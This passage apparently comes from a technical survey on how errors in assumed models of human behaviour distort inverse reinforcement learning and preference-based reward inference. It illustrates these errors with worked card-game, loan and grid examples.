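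Skalse and Abate use two standards for how close two rewards are. The weaker standard requires the rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They explain in a plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), that the weaker standard is enough for an observer who can compute the best policy. In most complex environments nobody can, so the rest of the ranking matters too.

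| Assumed model | Harmless if only the best policies matter | Harmless if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Softmax | Any process that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | A wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The softmax assumption can be quite wrong and still meet the weaker standard. Suppose a player values three decks at 10, 9 and 0. She picks her favourite 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An observer who assumes softmax choice will identify her favourite correctly. But he will think she likes the other two equally, so he won't know which to offer her if the favourite runs out.

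A maximum-entropy agent values both reward and randomness in its own choices. The formulas for the depot manager fit this model because they allow for randomness in his later decisions. Skalse and Abate's softmax agent instead values each action as if it would choose perfectly afterwards.

Confusing maximum-entropy choice with softmax choice can make an observer misidentify the best action. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room with ten levers that each pay 0.5. With a weight of 1 on randomness and no discounting, a maximum-entropy agent values the room at 0.5 + log 10, or about 2.8, and enters it 86% of the time. An observer who assumed softmax choice would wrongly conclude that the levers paid more than 1.

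None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The first adviser got a transition probability wrong, because he assumed Player 1 was acting on a different chance of a penalty from the one she was using. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in either would leave the learned reward's policies similar to those of the true reward. They could not check this, because they had no measure of how different two rewards were.

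### A distance between rewards

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between reward functions. The ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading. It would be tiny between a player who likes deck B a cent more than deck D and one who likes D a cent more than B, even though they prefer different decks. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make the distance large without changing what the player wants.

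Their measure, called STARC, removes differences that do not affect how a reward ranks policies. Many versions of a reward differ only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. From these, STARC selects the version $c(R)$ with the smallest Euclidean length. It then divides by that length and takes half the remaining distance:

$$s(R) = \frac{c(R)}{\lVert c(R)\rVert_2}, \qquad d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2.$$

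If $c(R)$ is zero, the agent is indifferent between all policies, and $s(R)$ is also zero. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate give about 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards, though by their formula two rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.

The distance $d$ also limits regret. If an agent follows the inferred reward, its loss under the true reward is at most a constant times $d$, measured as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. When $d$ is large, a large loss is possible.

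The first adviser's mistake is an example. Suppose Player 1 has the beliefs about decks A and C that make her choose among all four decks as Player 2 does. If the game is a single situation that keeps repeating, $c(R)$ subtracts the average of the four values from each value.

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's true values | −25 | −25 | 25 | 25 |
| Values the adviser infers | 24.3 | 50.7 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
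| True values, standardised | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inferred values, standardised | −0.52 | 0.75 | −0.38 | 0.15 |

Half the distance between the last two rows is 0.79, so the inferred reward is further from the true reward than an unrelated one would be. The adviser who follows it draws from B and loses the full $50 difference between the best and worst decks.

Skalse and Abate use this distance to describe every way people can depart from the softmax and maximum-entropy models without causing a large error in the inferred reward. The error stays below a given limit exactly when each person behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within that limit of their own. Player 1 behaves like an informed player whose reward is 0.79 away from hers.

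### How a small error becomes a large one

The 2024 results contradict the earlier expectation. If an agent's actions have any effect on what happens next, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one when there is even the smallest error in the discount factor. This holds for any model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones.

For example, suppose a woman can borrow $9,500 now and repay $10,000 next month. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 a month, so the loan is worth nothing to her and she accepts about half of such offers. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.96 calculates that she loses $100 in present value, and concludes that she gets $100 worth of pleasure from borrowing itself. If he managed her money, he might take out a loan for her that she had to repay the same day with an $80 fee, because he thinks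 she would enjoy the borrowing more than she would mind the fee.

The false pleasure grows with the loan, from $1 if she repays $100 to $10,000 if she repays $1 million. Skalse and Abate put no limit on how much reward can move through time in this way, so the false pleasure created by a tiny error in the discount factor can outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

They prove a similar result for transition probabilities. In their example, the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose it gets −1 for moving straight and 2 for moving diagonally. Going right is worth 1 on average, so the agent often does it. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery will infer that the agent likes moving straight right, even though it dislikes that.

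A small error in the observed policy can also lead to a large error in the inferred reward. With a softmax sensitivity of 0.1 per dollar, a player who values B one cent more than D chooses B 50.025% of the time, and a player with the opposite preference chooses B 49.975% of the time. Their policies are almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. Ruling out such tiny rewards would not help, because even a large reward can consist mostly of a constant that the agent receives whatever it does.

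These are worst-case results, so a model loses its guarantee if even one pair of rewards is bad. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who knows more about the true reward may be able to rule out the bad pairs. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, an error in the discount factor does no harm, because the factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

Such knowledge would help in the depot manager's case. If the observer knew the cost of a replacement, misjudging the manager's belief about the chance of wear by one percentage point would change the inferred reward for keeping a sound engine by only $14.48.

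### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with bad news. They consider an observer who fits a reward with parameters $\theta$ by choosing the values that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true policy $\pi^*$,

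$$D(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is zero if the two policies agree in state $s$. When actions are continuous, they prove that for any set of recorded actions there is a true policy as close as one likes to the assumed one that still leads to a huge error. The squared error in $\theta$ exceeds half the largest value it could possibly have.

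In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a low $\theta$ means that she prefers low numbers. But if her $\theta$ is almost 0, she also greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1, so an observer who sees her pick 1 will wrongly infer that $\theta$ is near 1. The interval has to be so narrow that she would hardly ever pick from it, yet the choice that the observer sees has to fall there. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

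Their main result excludes these cases by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Then, on average over the datasets the person might produce,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert_2^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right].$$

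The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the parameters, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound on the squared distance is linear in the divergence, so an observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the distance.

Ordinary behaviour can violate this condition, even though it sounds natural. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

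Both policies in the bound use the person's true parameters $\theta^*$, so an observer can't calculate the divergence without already knowing the reward. Suppose the first adviser treats the weight on losses as the unknown parameter. At Player 1's true weight of 1, his model predicts that she will choose B over D 0.7% of the time, but she does so 78% of the time. The divergence is about 3.4, which is large. But he lowers the weight to 0.342 to fit her choices, and his predictions then match them perfectly, so he sees no sign of an error.

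### Simulated biases and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the bound by giving simulated human agents known biases. In three small grids, an agent could take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer point worth 1. It had a 30% chance of moving in a direction it had not chosen. Agents that underestimated this chance headed for the distant goal too often, and short-sighted agents stopped too soon. An observer who ignored these biases misjudged the goal's value, but the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the agent's actual policy and the one the observer assumed.

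They also used the size of each bias to bound that divergence. These bounds are linear too, but can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and the grids' discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 750, over 200 times the figure for the first adviser's mistake. The evidence that these biases do limited damage therefore comes more from the small errors in the simulations than from the bounds.

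The pattern was similar in the video game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of a landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. The researchers then collected flights by ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the observer's model of the pilot changed from near-optimal to the imitation of these people, the error in its estimate of the pad's position fell steadily.

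This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer. A psychologist who adds one real bias to a model and leaves out another may not make it steadily more accurate. The unknown reward was also a single number, the position of the pad. Chan and colleagues' 2021 experiments provide more varied evidence, using many biases from psychology. Skalse and Abate cite them as showing that wrong models can cause large errors and that making the models less wrong can reduce those errors.

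### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups agree that a small error in the model can ruin the inference, but they disagree about how worrying this is, largely because they want different guarantees.

| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Any reward function, unless the observer restricts them | Bounded rewards whose parameters the data identify |
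| Error in the reward | Difference in how rewards rank policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| Error in the model | Any difference, including a tiny one in the discount factor | Average divergence at the true reward |
| Guarantee | Must hold for every reward considered | Holds on average over datasets, if the policies are log-concave |

The size of an error depends on how it is measured, as the players who differ by a cent show. If the unknown parameter is the amount in dollars by which a player prefers B to D, it is 0.01 for one player and −0.01 for the other. The squared distance between them is 0.0004, which is negligible, but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. An adviser who confuses the two players costs his client a cent per card, but the client had only that cent at stake in the choice.

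Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the data rarely identify a unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations, and warn that someone who relied on their bound when its conditions failed could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

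The hopeful conclusion seems right for a landing pad, where one bounded number is unknown and errors in the model have modest effects. It is less reassuring for people's values, where nobody has a complete list of the parameters. Even a linear relationship can be dangerous when the stakes are high. Misjudging the chance of deck B's penalty by just over four percentage points reverses the true ranking of B and D.

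### Better predictions, worse values

The model that best predicts a person's actions can still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) explain why in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong, it scores only 98. An observer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would then keep the first model, even though it is wrong about what she wants.

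One reply is that a closer look at the person's behaviour would favour the true explanation, since someone working towards a goal does the boring task in a particular way. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but cite a discouraging precedent. Linguists expected models that represented the tree structure of sentences to be better at predicting the next word, but for years simpler models that ignored this structure did better.

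Their second example is a simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A rational agent would start on the first day or not at all, because waiting only reduces the reward. If an observer assumes Alice is rational apart from softmax errors, then after six days he is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, his estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started, because he now attributes the whole sequence to random error. An observer who allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

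In this example, the behaviour eventually provided evidence against the wrong model. Often it cannot do so, because the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the fitted reward may not be the agent's own if the agent does not choose as the model assumes.

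Steinhardt and Evans also describe mistakes about what a person is able to do. An observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may infer that the person strongly dislikes it. More records of the same kind would only make the observer more confident. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions that depend closely on the reward, such as what the person does on day 100, instead of counting every day equally.

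### Guarantees since 2025

Newer work extends the positive results to harder problems, usually by restricting the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert fits the assumed model exactly, the loss from using the learned reward across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. If the expert doesn't fit, for example because the observer assumed the wrong amount of randomness in the expert's choices, an extra error remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

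This is much better than an unlimited error, and it does not contradict the 2024 theorems, which allow exceptions when the observer can restrict the rewards. But the guarantee is strongest for people who already choose well and so need little help. A misinformed player who keeps choosing a losing deck falls far short of the best policy, so the extra error may be large.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies an observer who learns a reward from comparisons, using an inexact model of a partly hidden environment. More comparisons reduce the statistical error in the reward, but they do not remove the error due to the inexact model. That error shrinks only as the square root of the error in the observer's beliefs about the hidden state, so making those beliefs a hundred times more accurate would reduce this part of the bound by a factor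 of ten.

Misspecification can also come from the learning program. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without first fitting a separate reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the language model cannot represent the true reward exactly, DPO finds the nearest reward the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. DPO can therefore reverse some of the preferences it was trained on, and its result can depend on how often each pair appears. A modified method with extra adjustable terms in the reward matched people's preferences better than DPO on comparisons not used in training.

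In that case, the method could infer the opposite of the people's preferences even if their choices were entirely rational. A better model of human error would not solve this problem, just as a more flexible language model would not have helped the first adviser discover that Player 1 was misinformed.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also describes the usual methods as brittle. It proposes training a program to learn the relationship between behaviour and reward from tasks where the reward is known, instead of choosing a behavioural model by hand. The observer must then assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks where the reward is unknown.

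## Methods that infer beliefs, biases and preferences together

An observer who assumes a single behavioural model decides what counts as a mistake before seeing any data. Some researchers instead estimate a person's beliefs or biases along with the reward. Behaviour alone rules out no reward, so they must also make an assumption, but they state it explicitly, so readers can dispute it.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) call the factors that a researcher imposes normative and the factors that she learns from the data descriptive. For example, she might impose a utility function on a group of doctors and then measure how optimistic or inflexible they are compared with someone who pursued that utility perfectly. The framework also divides the planner into a part that turns observations into beliefs, where the card player who learns slowly from losses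 has a bias, and a part that turns beliefs into actions, where softmax errors occur. When Jarrett and colleagues sorted earlier methods this way, they found that nearly all of them treated the person as ideal or close to it, and so inferred only a utility function.

### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues wrote one of the exceptions. They describe an agent by its utilities $U$, its initial beliefs $p(s)$ about the state of the world, the steepness $k$ of its discounting, the reliability $\alpha$ of its choices, and its type $Y$, which says whether it discounts at all and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Writing $\theta$ for all five together, they apply Bayes' rule to a sequence of actions:

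$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that an agent of this kind would take the observed actions. The agent chooses by the softmax rule, weights a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The second factor is the observer's prior, which is uniform over a bounded range for each component.

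An agent that discounts hyperbolically acts differently depending on whether it is naive or sophisticated. A naive agent expects to value things later as it does now, so it takes the short route to the vegetarian café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in and takes the long route.

The long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed today. With some invented numbers, we can work out what an observer should conclude from seeing a woman take this route to the café. Suppose she takes it with these probabilities:

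| | Thinks the noodle shop is open | Knows it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants noodles most | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Does not want noodles most | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three low figures allow for random error and for a wish to avoid the doughnuts. If the observer initially considers all four combinations equally likely, the probability that the woman wanted noodles and thought the shop was open rises to 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The total probability that she wanted noodles is 0.83, as is the total probability that she thought the shop was open.

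These two conclusions depend on each other. If the observer then learns that the woman had already seen the "closed" sign, the probability that she wanted noodles falls back to 0.5, because someone who knew about the closure would be equally likely to take this walk whether or not they wanted noodles. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their program's results, where a high value for noodles made the walk more plausible only when the agent strongly believed that the shop was open.

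The answer also depends on the prior. If the observer had thought at the start that only one person in 20 would be unaware of the closure, they would put the probability that the woman wanted noodles at 0.58 after the walk, not 0.83.

Because the two card players choose alike, the relative probability of the two explanations depends only on the observer's prior. An observer who thinks Player 1's false belief and Player 2's unusual taste equally probable before the game will still think so afterwards, however many cards are played.

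A uniform prior still favors some conclusions over others, and which ones it favors depends on the quantity it is uniform over. Suppose the observer knows only that a player gives a lost dollar between half and twice the weight of a won dollar. If her prior is uniform over the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight, she gives the player a one-in-three chance of minding losses less than he likes gains. If it is uniform over the inverse ratio, the chance is two in three.

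### Testing the program against human judgement

In one test, the program was given data on an agent who chose the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. The agent took the long way round to the café, which makes sense for someone who foresees temptation, and the two trips to the doughnut shop could be cases of giving in. A model without this kind of inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and can account for the café trip only as random error.

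Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks.

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the facts, and showed them earlier walks suggesting that he liked the café. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, 31 for the short route and 40 for the long one, wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew. The three explanations that best fitted their answers were also the program's top three. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation.
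- Of 50 people who saw the three-walk case, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café.

The written explanations are the most persuasive of these results, because people suggested false beliefs as an explanation without prompting. The three-walk result is weaker, since 54% of 50 people is only two more than half. All three experiments use human opinion as the standard, so if people systematically misread each other, a program that agreed with them would make the same error. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

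The program can find only explanations that its designers included. All its agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so none of them learns slowly from losses. If a real player did, the program would have to attribute her choices either to a stubborn initial belief that penalties are rare or to little concern about losses.

The program also has to infer discounting and utility from the same few walks, and a strong liking for the café with steep discounting fits them about as well as a milder liking with milder discounting. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that could help. It shows that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

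### What people think other people know

Psychologists use the same kind of inference, under the name of Bayesian theory of mind, as a model of how people read one another. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) builds on work by Baker and colleagues from 2017. An observer who sees only an agent's actions considers every possible combination of goal, beliefs and states of the world. The observer first weights each combination by how likely its goal, first state and first belief are, and then at every step multiplies the weight $w$ by three probabilities:

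$$w \leftarrow w \times \Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{belief, goal}) \times \Pr(\text{new state} \mid \text{old state, action}) \times \Pr(\text{new belief} \mid \text{new state}).$$

At each step, the agent acts on its latest belief and its goal, the world changes, and the agent forms a new belief. The observer judges how probable a goal and a set of beliefs are by adding up the weights of all the combinations that contain them.

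The study then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and only the observer is ignorant, which makes the calculation manageable. The program lists every combination of goal and starting state, and after each action multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of that action. An observer who made this assumption about a card player could work out from her choices where the money was. But he would misread Player 1, concluding either that deck B was profitable or that she had an unusual taste for it.

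When several people interact, each person's choice also depends on what they expect the others to do. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from social behaviour, calculates the value of each action by averaging over the agent's beliefs about what the others will do. If everyone's beliefs are correct, the result is an equilibrium. The beliefs differ when people reason about each other to only a limited depth, but the reward keeps the same form.

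The choice between these assumptions can change an observer's conclusions about people's motives. In Manski's ultimatum game, if responders would in fact accept much less than half, an observer who assumed equilibrium would mistake a selfish proposer's caution for generosity.

### Learning a false belief from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to learn a person's beliefs in situations where her goal is known, and then use those beliefs to interpret her behaviour where it is not. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person follows the softmax rule but may be wrong about what her actions do. Each training task $i$ has a known reward $R_i$, and the person has the same beliefs $T$ about the results of her actions in every task. The value of an action to her is

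$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right].$$

The program looks for the beliefs that make her recorded actions most likely across all the tasks. One task is not enough, because if she always has the same destination, anything she does looks sensible under the belief that every action leads straight there. With many destinations, the same beliefs have to explain her attempts to reach each of them. The researchers also tried a further restriction, that she could expect an action to lead only to places that some action can really reach.

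They first tested the method on simulated people moving around a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the destination. The buttons did not do what these people expected, so pressing "left" might move them down. The program recovered their beliefs more accurately with more tasks, and more easily when the buttons were mixed up in the same way on every square.

The two-stage method could then infer accurate rewards from behaviour that had misled a standard method. A program that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle learn without known rewards, but that this usually proved too difficult in practice.

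Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the video game that Hong and colleagues later used. The program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. To help them, it used this finding to infer where a player expected the craft to go each time she pressed a button, then fired the engine that would bring the craft closest to that point.

With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about the physics. The improvement is therefore only indirect evidence that the program had found the players' real beliefs. The researchers tested the inference of unknown rewards only on simulated people.

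The same idea would distinguish the two card players. Suppose an experimenter cancels the usual payments and pays $100 for every penalty card a player finds. Player 1 thinks that 1 card in 20 carries a penalty in deck B and 1 in 10 in deck D, so she expects to earn $5 per card from B and $10 per card from D. With a softmax sensitivity of 0.1 per dollar, she will choose D 62% of the time. Player 2 knows that penalties are equally common in both decks and will choose each deck half the time. Once the observer knows Player 1's belief, he can work out from her choices in the ordinary game that she gives losses their full weight.

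The experimenter would have to keep the results of the hunt secret until the end, or Player 1 would learn from them and correct the belief. Reddy and colleagues similarly assume that beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it unintuitive. The assumption is less reasonable for someone in the middle of the Iowa Gambling Task, who learns something from every card. The method also works best when the belief is simple. In their continuous tasks, the belief had at most seven adjustable parameters.

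*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about learning beliefs from a known utility. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two treatments, a hidden variable determines which one works, and the agent wants only to cure the patient. The researcher changes the situation until the agent switches from one treatment to the other. At that point the two treatments must have equal expected utility, and the researcher can solve this equation for what the agent thinks the treatments do.

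The general theorem covers agents that respond well to a family of changes, including some that hide information from them. If an agent's regret never exceeds $\delta$, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility, and the error approaches zero as $\delta$ does. The theorem is therefore about agents that understand their environment, so it offers little help with Player 1, who chooses poorly because she lacks that understanding.

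### Learning the planner itself

A researcher who isn't sure which biases a person has could try to learn the whole planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) represented the planner as a neural network that takes a description of an environment and a reward, and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption does not exclude a planner that pursues the opposite of every reward, so they needed a further assumption and tried two.

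In one version, the program is given the person's rewards for some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the others. In the other version, it is given no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The researchers first trained the planner network to imitate simulated rational agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

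They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent in 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half also made softmax errors. The score was the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible true reward.

| What the program assumed | Average score |
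|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent makes softmax choices | 79.7% |
| Some rewards are known; the planner is learned | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to rational; the planner is learned | 86.4% |
| No rewards are known and the planner has no rational starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore gained about 7 to 10 percentage points over the softmax assumption. But the network only approximates planning, which lowers its score. When the agent was perfectly rational, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned ones scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, and that for the foreseeable future researchers will need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

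Their detailed results favour learning more when people make random errors. The exact planner did well with every agent that made no random errors, even those with biases it didn't account for. But it scored below 9% with two of the error-prone agents, which lowered its average to 71.9%.

The version without a rational starting point also shows that accurate predictions can be misleading. The researchers moved the walls of the grids and tested how well each program predicted the agents' next actions. For the perfectly rational agent, this version had inferred an almost useless reward but still predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that began near rationality.

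All these agents were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people plan consistently enough for the method to work. Shah and colleagues consider their first assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, a person's biases in a maze may reveal little about her biases in a card game.

Knowing a person's bias can make it easier for an observer to infer her preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so the observer can't infer her preference from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the prize she values more. But an observer who didn't know she was an optimist might conclude that she valued the prize enough to risk falling in.

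### Comparing short runs

People can also reveal their goals by judging behaviour. In a common method, a person sees two short runs of a robot's behaviour and says which is better. Under the usual model, the person tends to prefer the run with the larger total reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that this model ignores what the person expects to happen after the run ends.

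In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. In run A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In run B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Run A has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would prefer B because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A.

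Suppose that the grid doesn't wrap around but the person thinks it does. An earlier model scores each step by how far it falls short of the best available one. An observer who used that model, and knew about the wall, would have to explain the preference for A by supposing that the person attaches a large reward to moving left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a run of $T$ steps by its bootstrapped return,

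$$V(s_T) + r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is what the person expects to follow from the state in which the run ends. The program learns $r$ and $V$ from the comparisons, without assuming that $V$ is accurate. The false belief then appears as a high expected value at the left edge, and the reward stays with the treasure.

Two axioms support this separation. They concern lotteries, which here means probability distributions over endless futures.

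- **Axiom 1.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. She prefers the one with the higher long-run total.
- **Axiom 2.** There is some way the person imagines the future unfolding such that she prefers one short run to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that begins with it and continues as she imagines.

The second axiom also requires the start of an imagined future to have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. By the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ then reproduces all the person's comparisons between short runs, and in any such pair, $r$ expresses her preferences between lotteries.

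The proof starts from the average reward per step, $\bar r$, in the future she imagines. Where that future starts has no lasting effect, so the average is the same wherever a run ends. Subtracting it from every step leaves a finite total, $V(s_T)$, for everything after the run. Her comparisons therefore depend on the sum of $r - \bar r$ over the run, plus $V(s_T)$. The future she imagines affects the reward only through the constant $\bar r$, and subtracting a constant from every step doesn't change which lotteries she prefers.

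Axiom 2 is the main normative assumption because it determines which mistakes a person can make. She may be completely wrong about how the world works or what the robot will do next, but given those beliefs, she must compare runs according to her real goals. If she always picked the run she liked less, she would break the axiom, and the program would learn the reverse of her reward. If she was swayed by how graceful the robot looked, without caring about grace, the program would learn a reward that favors grace. In both cases the fitted model could predict her comparisons perfectly, so nobody could detect the error from the comparisons alone.

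The runs also need to start in different states. Suppose every action has a deterministic result, and we shape the reward by adding $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t+1})$ to each step and $\Phi$ to the expected future. The intermediate terms cancel, so a run's score rises by $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run starts. Comparing two runs can therefore distinguish the shaped reward from the original if they start in different states, but not if they start in the same state, because then both scores rise by the same amount.

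Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. Their comparisons differed, but the program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the expected future influenced the choices more, and faster when both runs ended on the same square, because the expected futures then cancelled out.

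The method fails if people judge runs differently than it assumes. If they score each step by how far it falls short of what they wrongly think is best, none of the three models recovers their real goals. The theorem doesn't address how people make these comparisons, which is a psychological question.

A person's opinion of the robot also affects what she expects to happen after a run. Someone who thinks it clumsy may prefer a run that keeps well away from a cliff, even if she cares only about speed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on such preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that giving people different impressions of an agent's abilities changed both their beliefs about it and their preferences. It also shows that an agent can learn a worse policy when people misjudge its abilities.

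A method that infers preferences can mistake a means for an end if it leaves out the future a person expects. A chess player likes capturing the opponent's queen because it usually leads to a win, but a program that adds up only the reward within each run may learn to value the capture itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple example that this mistake leads to highly undesirable outcomes in some environments.

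The card game illustrates an advantage of comparisons over ordinary choices. Suppose each player compares two finished ten-card runs, one from deck B and one from deck D, each with its usual single penalty. The game then ends, so neither player needs to consider future play.

| | Value of the run from B | Value of the run from D | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −250 | 250 | D |
| Player 2, judging card by card | 507 | 382 | B |

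Player 1 can see how many penalties there were, so her belief about the odds no longer matters. Marklund and Van Roy likewise suggest that comparisons may require weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning does, because the person sees outcomes as well as actions. An experimenter would still have to decide how to present the runs, because Player 2 switches to D when he sees only the totals.

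### Corrections, off switches and statements

People reveal their preferences in many other ways, for example when they push a robot aside or tell it what to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such signals as choices. The observer has to specify the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options that the person was choosing from, and a grounding function $\psi$ that says what robot behaviour each option stands for. The person then chooses option $c$ with probability

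$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)},$$

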